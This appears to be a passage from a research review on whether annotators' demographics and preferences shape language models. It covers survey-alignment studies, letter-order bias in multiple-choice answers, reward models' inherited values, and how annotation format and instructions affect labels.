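The comparison of davinci with text-davinci-003 has another weakness. According to the researchers, text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built from a different model, code-davinci-002. The survey didn't include code-davinci-002, so some of the difference between the two models' results could have existed before any annotator's work entered the training.

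### Matching the survey to InstructGPT's annotators

Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's models fit best are similar to the people who annotated the data for InstructGPT. OpenAI reported that these annotators were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. Almost none were over 65.

Of these characteristics, education fits best. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, people with postgraduate education lost half as much alignment as people who hadn't finished high school. Age doesn't fit. If young annotators had pulled the model towards their own opinions, it should have moved closer to young people relative to older ones, but the gap shrank. Davinci matched people under 30 better than people over 65 by 0.025, and text-davinci-003 did so by only 0.002. The base models already represented older people poorly, and this weakness had almost disappeared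 in the most heavily trained model, which counts against Santurkar and colleagues' suggestion that the lack of older annotators may help to explain it.

The fit fell by nearly the same amount for Asian Americans (0.085) and white Americans (0.086). It is unclear what this comparison could reveal, since all of Pew's respondents live in the United States and many of InstructGPT's annotators lived in Southeast Asia. A Filipino contractor and an Asian American survey respondent may have little in common politically. The annotator demographics that Santurkar and colleagues cite don't include politics or income, so nobody can use them to check whether the annotators were liberal or well paid.

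In a footnote, the researchers say that their results agree with the reported demographics, but that they cannot conclude the survey reveals the makeup of the annotator pool, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data or annotators behind its commercial models. The 40 or so contractors hired for the InstructGPT research may not have worked on text-davinci-003. The comparison of Perspective with new annotators had the same limitation, since Jigsaw never documented who labelled its training data.

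### Answers that follow the letter A

A more basic objection is that a model's answers may have little to do with the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), using 43 language models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey on topics such as sex, health insurance, work and income, and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

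People's answers split evenly on some of these questions and unevenly on others. For example, about half of Americans are women, but few people have given birth in the past year. The base models' answers barely reflected this variation. A model that divided its probability evenly among the options on one question tended to do so on the others, and a model that put nearly all its probability on one option did so throughout. How evenly the probability was divided varied much more between models than between questions.

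The likely explanation was that models favour certain letters. To measure this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with its answers in different orders and calculated

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{the model picks "A"}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of options. A model that answers from the content alone should pick "A" in $1/k$ of cases on average, because each answer spends an equal amount of time in first place. All of the models showed substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and further training on instructions or human preferences didn't remove it.

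The researchers also replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins even more English sentences than "A". The small models then preferred "I". When the researchers used only labels that are about equally common in English, the models relied more on the answer's position in the list.

Suppose a model gives answer "A" a probability of 70% whatever the question is. If it is asked for a person's sex, it will seem to represent a population that is 70% male when "male" is listed first and 70% female when "female" is listed first. Averaging over both orders gives 50% for each, which correctly describes the model, since its answer depends only on the order of the options.

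Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made this adjustment for all their questions, using every possible order where they could. The base models' answers then split almost perfectly evenly, regardless of the model's size or the question. Models with further training varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the American population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

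Census questions may be a hard test of this. They ask about "this person" without describing anyone, so an even split could be the most sensible answer. But the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the work with opinion surveys, including the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues used.

### Why an even-handed model seems to favour some groups

A model that divides its answers evenly on every question has a different alignment with each group. In the example about company data, the group that answered 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% scores 0.83 with such a model, while a group that answered 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% scores only 0.63. The model appears to represent the first group better only because the people in that group disagree more with one another. Any other model with even answers would also score higher with the first group, whoever had annotated its data.

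On the Pew questions, this explains much of what Santurkar and colleagues found in base models. People with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics gave the most evenly divided answers in their demographic categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models fitted poorly, gave the least evenly divided answers in theirs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that a group's alignment score mostly reflects how divided the group is. They suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could also be an artefact of how models respond to the letters and order of the answer options.

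Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, which had used the most computing power in their initial training, were exceptions on the Pew questions. With the answers in the survey's own order, the groups these models matched best were not the most evenly divided ones. The paper concludes that the general pattern holds for all models after adjustment, but the sentence reporting the adjusted result for the exceptions is incomplete and names only Llama 2 70B Chat, so it is unclear whether the two Llama 3 models followed the pattern. If they didn't, the objection may be weaker for large, heavily trained models, which are also the ones most people use.

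### How far the objection reaches text-davinci-003

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of the Pew experiment because of the cost. They tested text-davinci-003 only on census questions, so their suggestion about the liberal shift is untested for the model that showed it most clearly.

Santurkar and colleagues had run a partial check in which they shuffled the options of each question once, used the same order for every model, and scored the models again. If text-davinci-003 had been choosing by letter, the shuffle would have changed which opinions it chose. The table shows each model's alignment with Democrats minus its alignment with Republicans, calculated from the study's scores. A positive number means the model fits Democrats better.

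| Model | Further training | Survey's own order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | None | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Instructions | +0.019 | −0.011 |
| davinci | None | +0.012 | −0.003 |
| text-davinci-001 | Written answers | +0.011 | +0.034 |
| text-davinci-002 | Written answers | +0.020 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | +0.039 | +0.047 |

The result for AI21's j1-grande supports the objection. Further training seems to have moved the model towards Democrats when the survey's order was used, and towards Republicans when the order was shuffled. Both shifts are small, and a researcher who had used only one order could have confidently reached either conclusion.

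All three of OpenAI's large feedback-trained models still lean towards Democrats after the answers are shuffled, and by more than before. The particular shuffle is unlikely to be the reason, because every model received the same order and none of the others leaned towards Democrats afterwards. OpenAI's fourth feedback-trained model, the small text-ada-001, fitted Republicans slightly better in both orders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over many orders, which removes letter bias more thoroughly, but even with a single shuffle, most of the effect of one letter should cancel out over 1,498 questions.

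The evenness of the groups' answers doesn't explain the party lean either. A base model's score roughly indicates how evenly divided a group is, because base models' adjusted answers are nearly even. Davinci's shuffled scores were 0.784 for Democrats and 0.787 for Republicans, so the two parties are probably about equally divided. Text-davinci-003's were 0.703 for Democrats and 0.656 for Republicans, so something about the content of its answers must have favoured Democrats.

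The shifts in education and income are less certain. In the two-group example, if a model changes from even answers to always choosing "a great deal", the most common answer in both groups, its alignment with the more divided group falls from 0.83 to 0.67 and its alignment with the more united group rises from 0.63 to 0.87. The ranking reverses even though the model favours neither group's opinion over the other's. People with less education and lower incomes had the highest scores with davinci, which suggests that their answers were the most evenly divided. Their scores would therefore fall the most if a model became very certain, whatever answers it chose. The same effect could explain why older people's scores fell less than younger people's, since older people's answers were the least divided of any age group. Education also overlaps with party, so part of the shift towards postgraduates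 may reflect the shift towards Democrats.

According to Santurkar and colleagues, OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on answers written by people, without reinforcement learning. In the shuffled order, these models already had most of the lean that text-davinci-003 shows. In the survey's order, the lean nearly doubles between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The table's scores therefore can't show how much the annotators' preferences added to the lean from the written answers or the different base model.

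### Reward models and less educated Southerners

Elle gave 493 of the Pew questions to seven publicly available reward models and turned each model's scores for the possible answers into a distribution. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were also a good match for people who earned under $30,000 and people who chose "other" as their political party. These results don't fit the idea that annotators' preferences made chatbots liberal, because reward models learn directly from preferences and would be expected to show the same lean.

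The seven models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in a similar order. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was strong for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.8), and weaker for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.3), so the choice of model affects the result for less educated people more than the result for people with low incomes.

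The groups that the seven reward models favour also fit davinci best in Santurkar and colleagues' scores. In their categories, these were Southerners, people who hadn't finished high school, people earning under $30,000 and supporters of other parties. Davinci was trained without a reward model or annotators' preferences. The reward models may rank the groups this way because their answers, like davinci's, are split almost evenly between the options. Elle instead takes the shared ranking as a sign of consistent bias in reward models.

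The method of turning scores into answers makes this more plausible. If $r(q,c)$ is the reward model's score for answer $c$ to question $q$, the share it receives is

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

Scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 give shares of 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%. Scores ten times as large rank the answers in the same order but give shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. A reward model that gives the answers similar scores will therefore look evenly divided, and will appear closest to whichever groups are most divided. Comparing each model with an even split, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would test this, as would comparing only how a model and a group rank the answers.

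The seven models had less in common on other tests. Given a choice between a stereotyped sentence, its opposite and an irrelevant one, two preferred the stereotype and several had no clear preference. Elle also told the models whose opinion to give, for example by adding that the respondent was born female, but this had little effect on how well the answers matched that group's.

The reward models may not have had human annotators. A developer can use another language model to compare the responses, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The title of the paper on Starling, one of the seven, names this method. Elle doesn't report who supplied the preferences for each model. A reward model trained on an AI system's choices has no annotators whose demographics it could reflect, although that system may have learned from people earlier. If Starling ranks the groups much as models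 trained on human choices do, the shared ranking probably has a cause other than those models' annotators.

Elle ran the models in 2024 and checked the effect of question format on only one item, which asked whether robots will take over the respondent's job. The order of the scores stayed the same when the format of that item changed, but one question is weak evidence about the other 492.

### Values that come from the base model

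Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to give scores. The reward model starts with everything the base model learned from its original text, including associations between words and approval or disapproval. Two companies could hire the same annotators and still end up with reward models that have different values because they started from different base models.

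*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that publicly available reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, differed systematically in their values from those built on Google's Gemma. The researchers gave each reward model a question and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They then used word lists from psychology to link the highest- and lowest-scoring words to particular values. This method avoids the multiple-choice format and its answer letters.

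Publicly available models also differ in their preference data, so this comparison could still reflect the annotators. The researchers addressed the problem in two ways. First, they looked at the base models before any preference training. If one base model gives a word a higher probability than another does, the difference

$$\log p_1(y \mid x) - \log p_2(y \mid x)$$

can serve as a score for the word $y$ in reply to the question $x$. It has the same form as the score that Chen and colleagues used to train models to imitate one annotator. Scores derived from the base models showed the same differences in values as the finished reward models.

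Second, they trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling the source and amount of preference data. The differences between base models reappeared. Since the preference data came from the same source, differences between annotators can't be the cause.

This experiment held the preference data fixed, a control that the surveys of finished models lack. It shows that reward models can differ in their values even when their annotators are the same. It doesn't show that annotators have no influence, because it can't measure what would happen if other people had supplied the data.

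### Rival causes of a match

If a chatbot's survey answers match Democrats' answers better than Republicans', regardless of the order of the options, the cause could be the annotators, the instructions they followed, the developer's policies, the base model or the survey itself.

The first two are hard to separate because annotators don't work from their own opinions alone. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's annotators and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers also chose annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a test. If the finished model matches the annotators, that may be because both match the researchers.

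Instructions can also produce behaviour that looks like a shared habit of the annotators. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer but many theories. Its developers suspect that such hedging comes partly from their instruction to reward humility about one's knowledge. Annotators from any country or party who followed that instruction would have pushed the model the same way. InstructGPT's reward models also predicted the choices of annotators outside the training data almost as well as those of annotators in it, perhaps partly because both groups had the same instructions.

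Developers also shape a model's opinions through other decisions, such as which prompts to train it on and which subjects it should avoid. The prompts for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, and the waiting list for access had started with OpenAI's own employees. A policy of not taking sides may not show up in a survey. Developers encourage feedback-trained models to decline contested questions, but when Santurkar and colleagues included refusal as an answer option, text-davinci-003 gave it a probability of about 2%, close to the 1.5% of people who refused. The same model might well decline if a user raised the subject in conversation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite evidence that a model's multiple-choice answer often doesn't match what it writes when it can answer freely.

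Overused words also have uncertain causes, but measuring them doesn't require a survey. Anyone can count the word "delve" in a chatbot's ordinary replies and check whether it appears far more often than in most people's writing. If it does, one possible cause is that the annotators came from places where the word is more common in formal English, which would make the overuse a pool trace. The first check is whether the annotators use or prefer the word more than similar people who never worked on the data. Other causes are possible too. The base model may already have used the word often, or the instructions may have asked for a formal tone. Annotators may also have preferred thorough answers that happened to contain it. To test this last possibility, a researcher could show annotators pairs of replies that are identical except that one has "delve" and the other "look into". If the annotators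 have no preference, the word probably spread because it appeared in replies they liked for other reasons.

To separate the effect of annotators from that of the base model, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed. Suppose a developer trains four chatbots, one for each pairing of two base models with two annotator pools, using the same prompts, responses and instructions. Each number below is a chatbot's alignment with Democrats minus its alignment with Republicans, averaged over many orders of the answer options.

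| | Base model 1 | Base model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator pool 1 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Annotator pool 2 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

Here, changing the annotators moves the lean by 0.01, and changing the base model moves it by 0.04. Someone who surveyed only the top-left chatbot would find a lean of 0.05 and, if pool 1 were mostly Democrats, would probably attribute all of it to them. Ali and colleagues compared rows by training the same models on different groups' ratings, but they measured how the chatbots wrote and didn't survey their opinions.

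## How annotation format changes what can be detected

An annotator's judgment depends partly on how the task is presented. Several experiments measure this by keeping the items fixed and changing the format, the screen layout or the instructions.

### Rating and comparing the same responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowdworkers judge 500 pairs of chatbot responses in two formats. Thirteen annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the two responses side by side and either chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each item.

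The response with the higher rating then counted as the preferred one. The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of the pairs. They picked opposite winners in 14.2%, and in the other 45% one format gave a tie where the other gave a winner.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between people, since each format had its own annotators. Bansal and colleagues also found that one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others using the same format 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. Agreement between the two formats, scored the same way, is nearly identical at 63.1%. But that figure compares combined judgments, which contain less noise than one person's, so it should be higher if the format made no difference. The format probably has some effect, though much less than the 40.6% suggests.

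GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, so the annotator was the same for both. Its ratings and comparisons agreed on 42% of pairs and gave opposite winners on 9%.

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same chatbot. Human judges compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the chatbot's win rate.

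| How the judges assessed responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Rating each separately | +5.0 | +4.3 |

In one row, the reward model trained on comparisons looks twice as good as the one trained on ratings, and in the next it looks slightly worse. It had more training data, with 46,500 comparisons against 24,600 ratings, but that can't explain why its advantage disappears when the judges give ratings. The training used no human judgments, so these results are not evidence that human annotators leave traces in models.

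Wang and colleagues found that format made little difference with human judgments of the HelpSteer2 responses. Their best reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher. The best one trained only on preferences scored 92.7. Training on ratings and then on preferences gave 93.7, so the two formats may record partly different information.

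### The same labels on different screens

Even when the format stays the same, the layout of the screen can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 annotators labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. One layout put both questions on a single screen, and two put them on consecutive screens. In the last two, annotators answered one question for all their tweets (up to 50) before starting on the other.

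Depending on the layout, 51.6% to 59.0% of labels marked a tweet as offensive, and 26.8% to 33.5% marked one as hate speech. Both shares were lowest in the single-screen layout.

Kern and colleagues then trained separate BERT classifiers on each layout's unaggregated labels. Agreement between layouts in the classifiers' predictions of offensive language ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Classifiers did no better when the test labels came from the same layout as the training labels. Each layout had its own group of about 180 annotators, and the paper doesn't compare two groups who used the same layout, so some of the difference between the classifiers could be ordinary variation between groups.

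A layout effect can easily look like a personal habit. If Ana always uses the single screen and Ben always answers the hate-speech question for all his tweets before moving on to the next question, Ana will tend to seem more lenient than Ben, even if they would give the same labels when using the same layout.

Labels can shift with task design even when language models do the annotating. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same tweets under 12 task designs. A model's median agreement with itself was 0.91 when it repeated the task under one design and 0.76 when the design changed. The share of tweets a model labelled as hateful or offensive varied across designs with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points across the five layouts used with human annotators. This doesn't prove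 that models are more sensitive to layout than people, because some of the models' designs also put six tweets in one prompt or asked for a confidence score.

### Instructions that invite or limit personal judgment

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues gave three randomly formed groups of 20 annotators the same 200 Twitter posts and asked which were hateful.

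| Instructions | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on the same scale as the classifiers' figures. Asking about criteria instead of feelings made no clear difference, but the detailed guidelines reduced disagreement between two annotators from about 26% of posts to 6%.

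*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports an experiment in which 104 people rated how harmful they found ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. The experiment encouraged 60 of them to draw on their own lives by having them first talk to a chatbot about their experience of the topic. The chatbot then wrote a short first-person account that they could reread as they worked. The spread of ratings for each post, measured as entropy, was 2.05 bits in the chatbot group and 1.88 bits in the other group. Five equally common ratings would give 2.32 bits. In a sample of written explanations, 51% of those from the chatbot group appealed to the annotator's own position or experience, compared with 21% of those from the other group.

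More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators are easier to recognise. It could come from stable differences between people or from each person answering less consistently, and neither experiment had annotators repeat the task to check which. Munir and colleagues also designed the posts so that people's backgrounds would affect how they read them, and ordinary posts would probably show a smaller effect.

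### No direct comparison of recognition

None of these experiments measured whether annotators could be recognised, and the two on instructions didn't train a model. Conversely, research on annotators often leaves out the effects of format. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how annotators' characteristics affect their labels, states that it doesn't account for the annotation setup or the order of the items. Any comparison of how recognisable annotators are across formats therefore relies on separate studies with different annotators, items and models.

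VariErr allows a rough comparison, within one dataset, between labels with explanations and labels alone. Chen and colleagues identified which of its four annotators had written a set of five labels with explanations 79% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For labels alone, the two annotators who differed most in how often they chose "neutral" did so about 60% and 44% of the time. Given only the number of "neutral" labels in a set of five, the best guess about which of these two had chosen them would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier could do better by also considering which items received each label, but the explanations clearly helped a great deal.

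A proper test would have the same people write answers, explain labels, give ratings and make comparisons for the same prompts. It would then measure how well annotators can be recognized from each format, using equal numbers of annotations or equal amounts of working time, since writing an answer takes much longer than choosing between two.

### Conditions that put more of the annotator into the model

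A model can learn much more about an annotator from free text than from a label, including how the annotator orders ideas and what advice they give. When annotators write the examples, as in the datasets that Geva and colleagues studied, these habits also appear in the model's input, whereas labeling an item leaves its text unchanged.

**Share of the dataset.** A model trained on pooled choices learns roughly the average annotator's behaviour. Compared with a pool without her, Ana changes the average rate for one kind of item by

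$$w\,(p_{\text{Ana}} - p_{\text{others}}),$$

where $w$ is her share of the annotations for that kind of item and the two $p$ terms are the rates at which she and the others make a particular choice. Suppose Ana prefers the softer reply 90% of the time and the others 50%. If she makes 2.5% of the comparisons on every subject, she raises the average by one percentage point. If she makes half of the comparisons about neighbours, she raises it by 20 points on that subject, even if her share of the whole dataset is still only 2.5%.

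Detailed guidelines leave less room for an annotator's own views, but they bring in the views of whoever wrote them. If 40 annotators apply the same rule, the model may learn it more consistently than it would learn any one annotator's taste. Röttger and colleagues point out that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators must fill with their own judgment. Individual differences may therefore remain mainly in unusual cases, where a test based on average agreement could easily miss them.

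When three people each choose one of two labels and a majority vote sets the training label, a split vote discards one of the three judgments. Two of the three possible pairs disagree in a split vote, so the share of judgments discarded is always half the rate at which pairs disagree. If the annotators in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues had worked in threes, a majority vote would have discarded about 13% of judgments with the question about personal feelings and 3% with the detailed guidelines. Aggregation therefore removes more when the instructions leave more room for personal judgment.

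Averaging ratings preserves some of the individual annotator's influence that a majority vote removes. If Ana rates a reply 2 and two others rate it 4, the majority rating is 4 and the average is 3.3. Ana's rating lowers the average, but a model trained on that average can't distinguish one strict annotator from three who were all slightly disappointed.

### Conditions that make an annotator easier to detect

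More annotations per person let researchers average out the noise. They could measure even a simple tendency only roughly from the ten labels that each person gave in the experiment by Munir and colleagues, but could measure it well from the 200 in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

If every annotator does twice as much work, each annotator's share of the data stays the same, and so does their effect on the average. However, the model has more examples from which to learn a faint pattern in any one annotator's writing.

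When several annotators label the same item, researchers can separate lasting differences between annotators from differences in content. In a case study by Chew and colleagues, annotators evaluated one another's labels, and some were persistently stricter than others.

Sharing items also reduces each person's influence, since three people who judge the same reply each supply only a third of the evidence about it. An annotator affects a model most if she alone judges every question on a topic, such as neighbours, but then researchers can't separate her taste from the peculiarities of those questions.

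**Retained identifiers.** Identifiers let researchers group annotations by person, which both averaging and unseen-annotator splits require. Deleting them before training leaves each person's habits in the written answers and choices in the comparisons, but makes them much harder to attribute. Deletion has a further effect only if the model itself uses the identifiers, as a model with annotator vectors does.

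Few public datasets meet enough of these conditions at once. Chen and colleagues report that datasets suitable for their method are scarce, since it needs persistent identifiers, several people's responses to the same items, individual decisions and a written explanation for each decision. A record of the layout each person used would also help, because without it a researcher could mistake an effect of the layout for a personal habit.

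### The strongest test for each format

| Format | Kind of trace shown | Strongest test | What it requires | Data or trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written example | Individual, in two of three datasets | Geva and colleagues moved some of one annotator's examples into the training set and measured accuracy on the rest | Identifiers, many examples from one person and repeated training | Trained model |
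| Explanation | Individual, among four people | Chen and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each person's annotations and tested whether groups of its outputs resembled that person's | Identifiers, shared items and about 250 to 300 annotations per person | Both |
| Label or rating | Group, by age, first language and education | Al Kuwatly and colleagues trained classifiers on different groups' labels for the same comments | Annotators' characteristics, six labels per comment from each group and repeated training | Trained model |
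| Pairwise preference | Individual taste for prose or lists | Movva and colleagues used a person's earlier choices to predict later ones | Identifiers and up to 16 earlier conversations per person | Data only |

The evidence for individual labels is stronger than the table suggests. Models that receive an annotator's identifier often predict that person's labels better, but their developers deliberately gave them a way to tell people apart. The table leaves out the likelihood test by Kandpal and colleagues because the writers they studied weren't annotators.

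The difference between explanations and pairwise preferences also reflects which tests researchers have run. Chen and colleagues trained each adapter on only one person's work, while Dumoulin and colleagues studied single annotators' preferences only in simulation. For an equivalent experiment with real annotators, researchers could train separate reward models on two people's choices between the same responses, then check whether each model predicts its own annotator's later choices better than the other annotator's.
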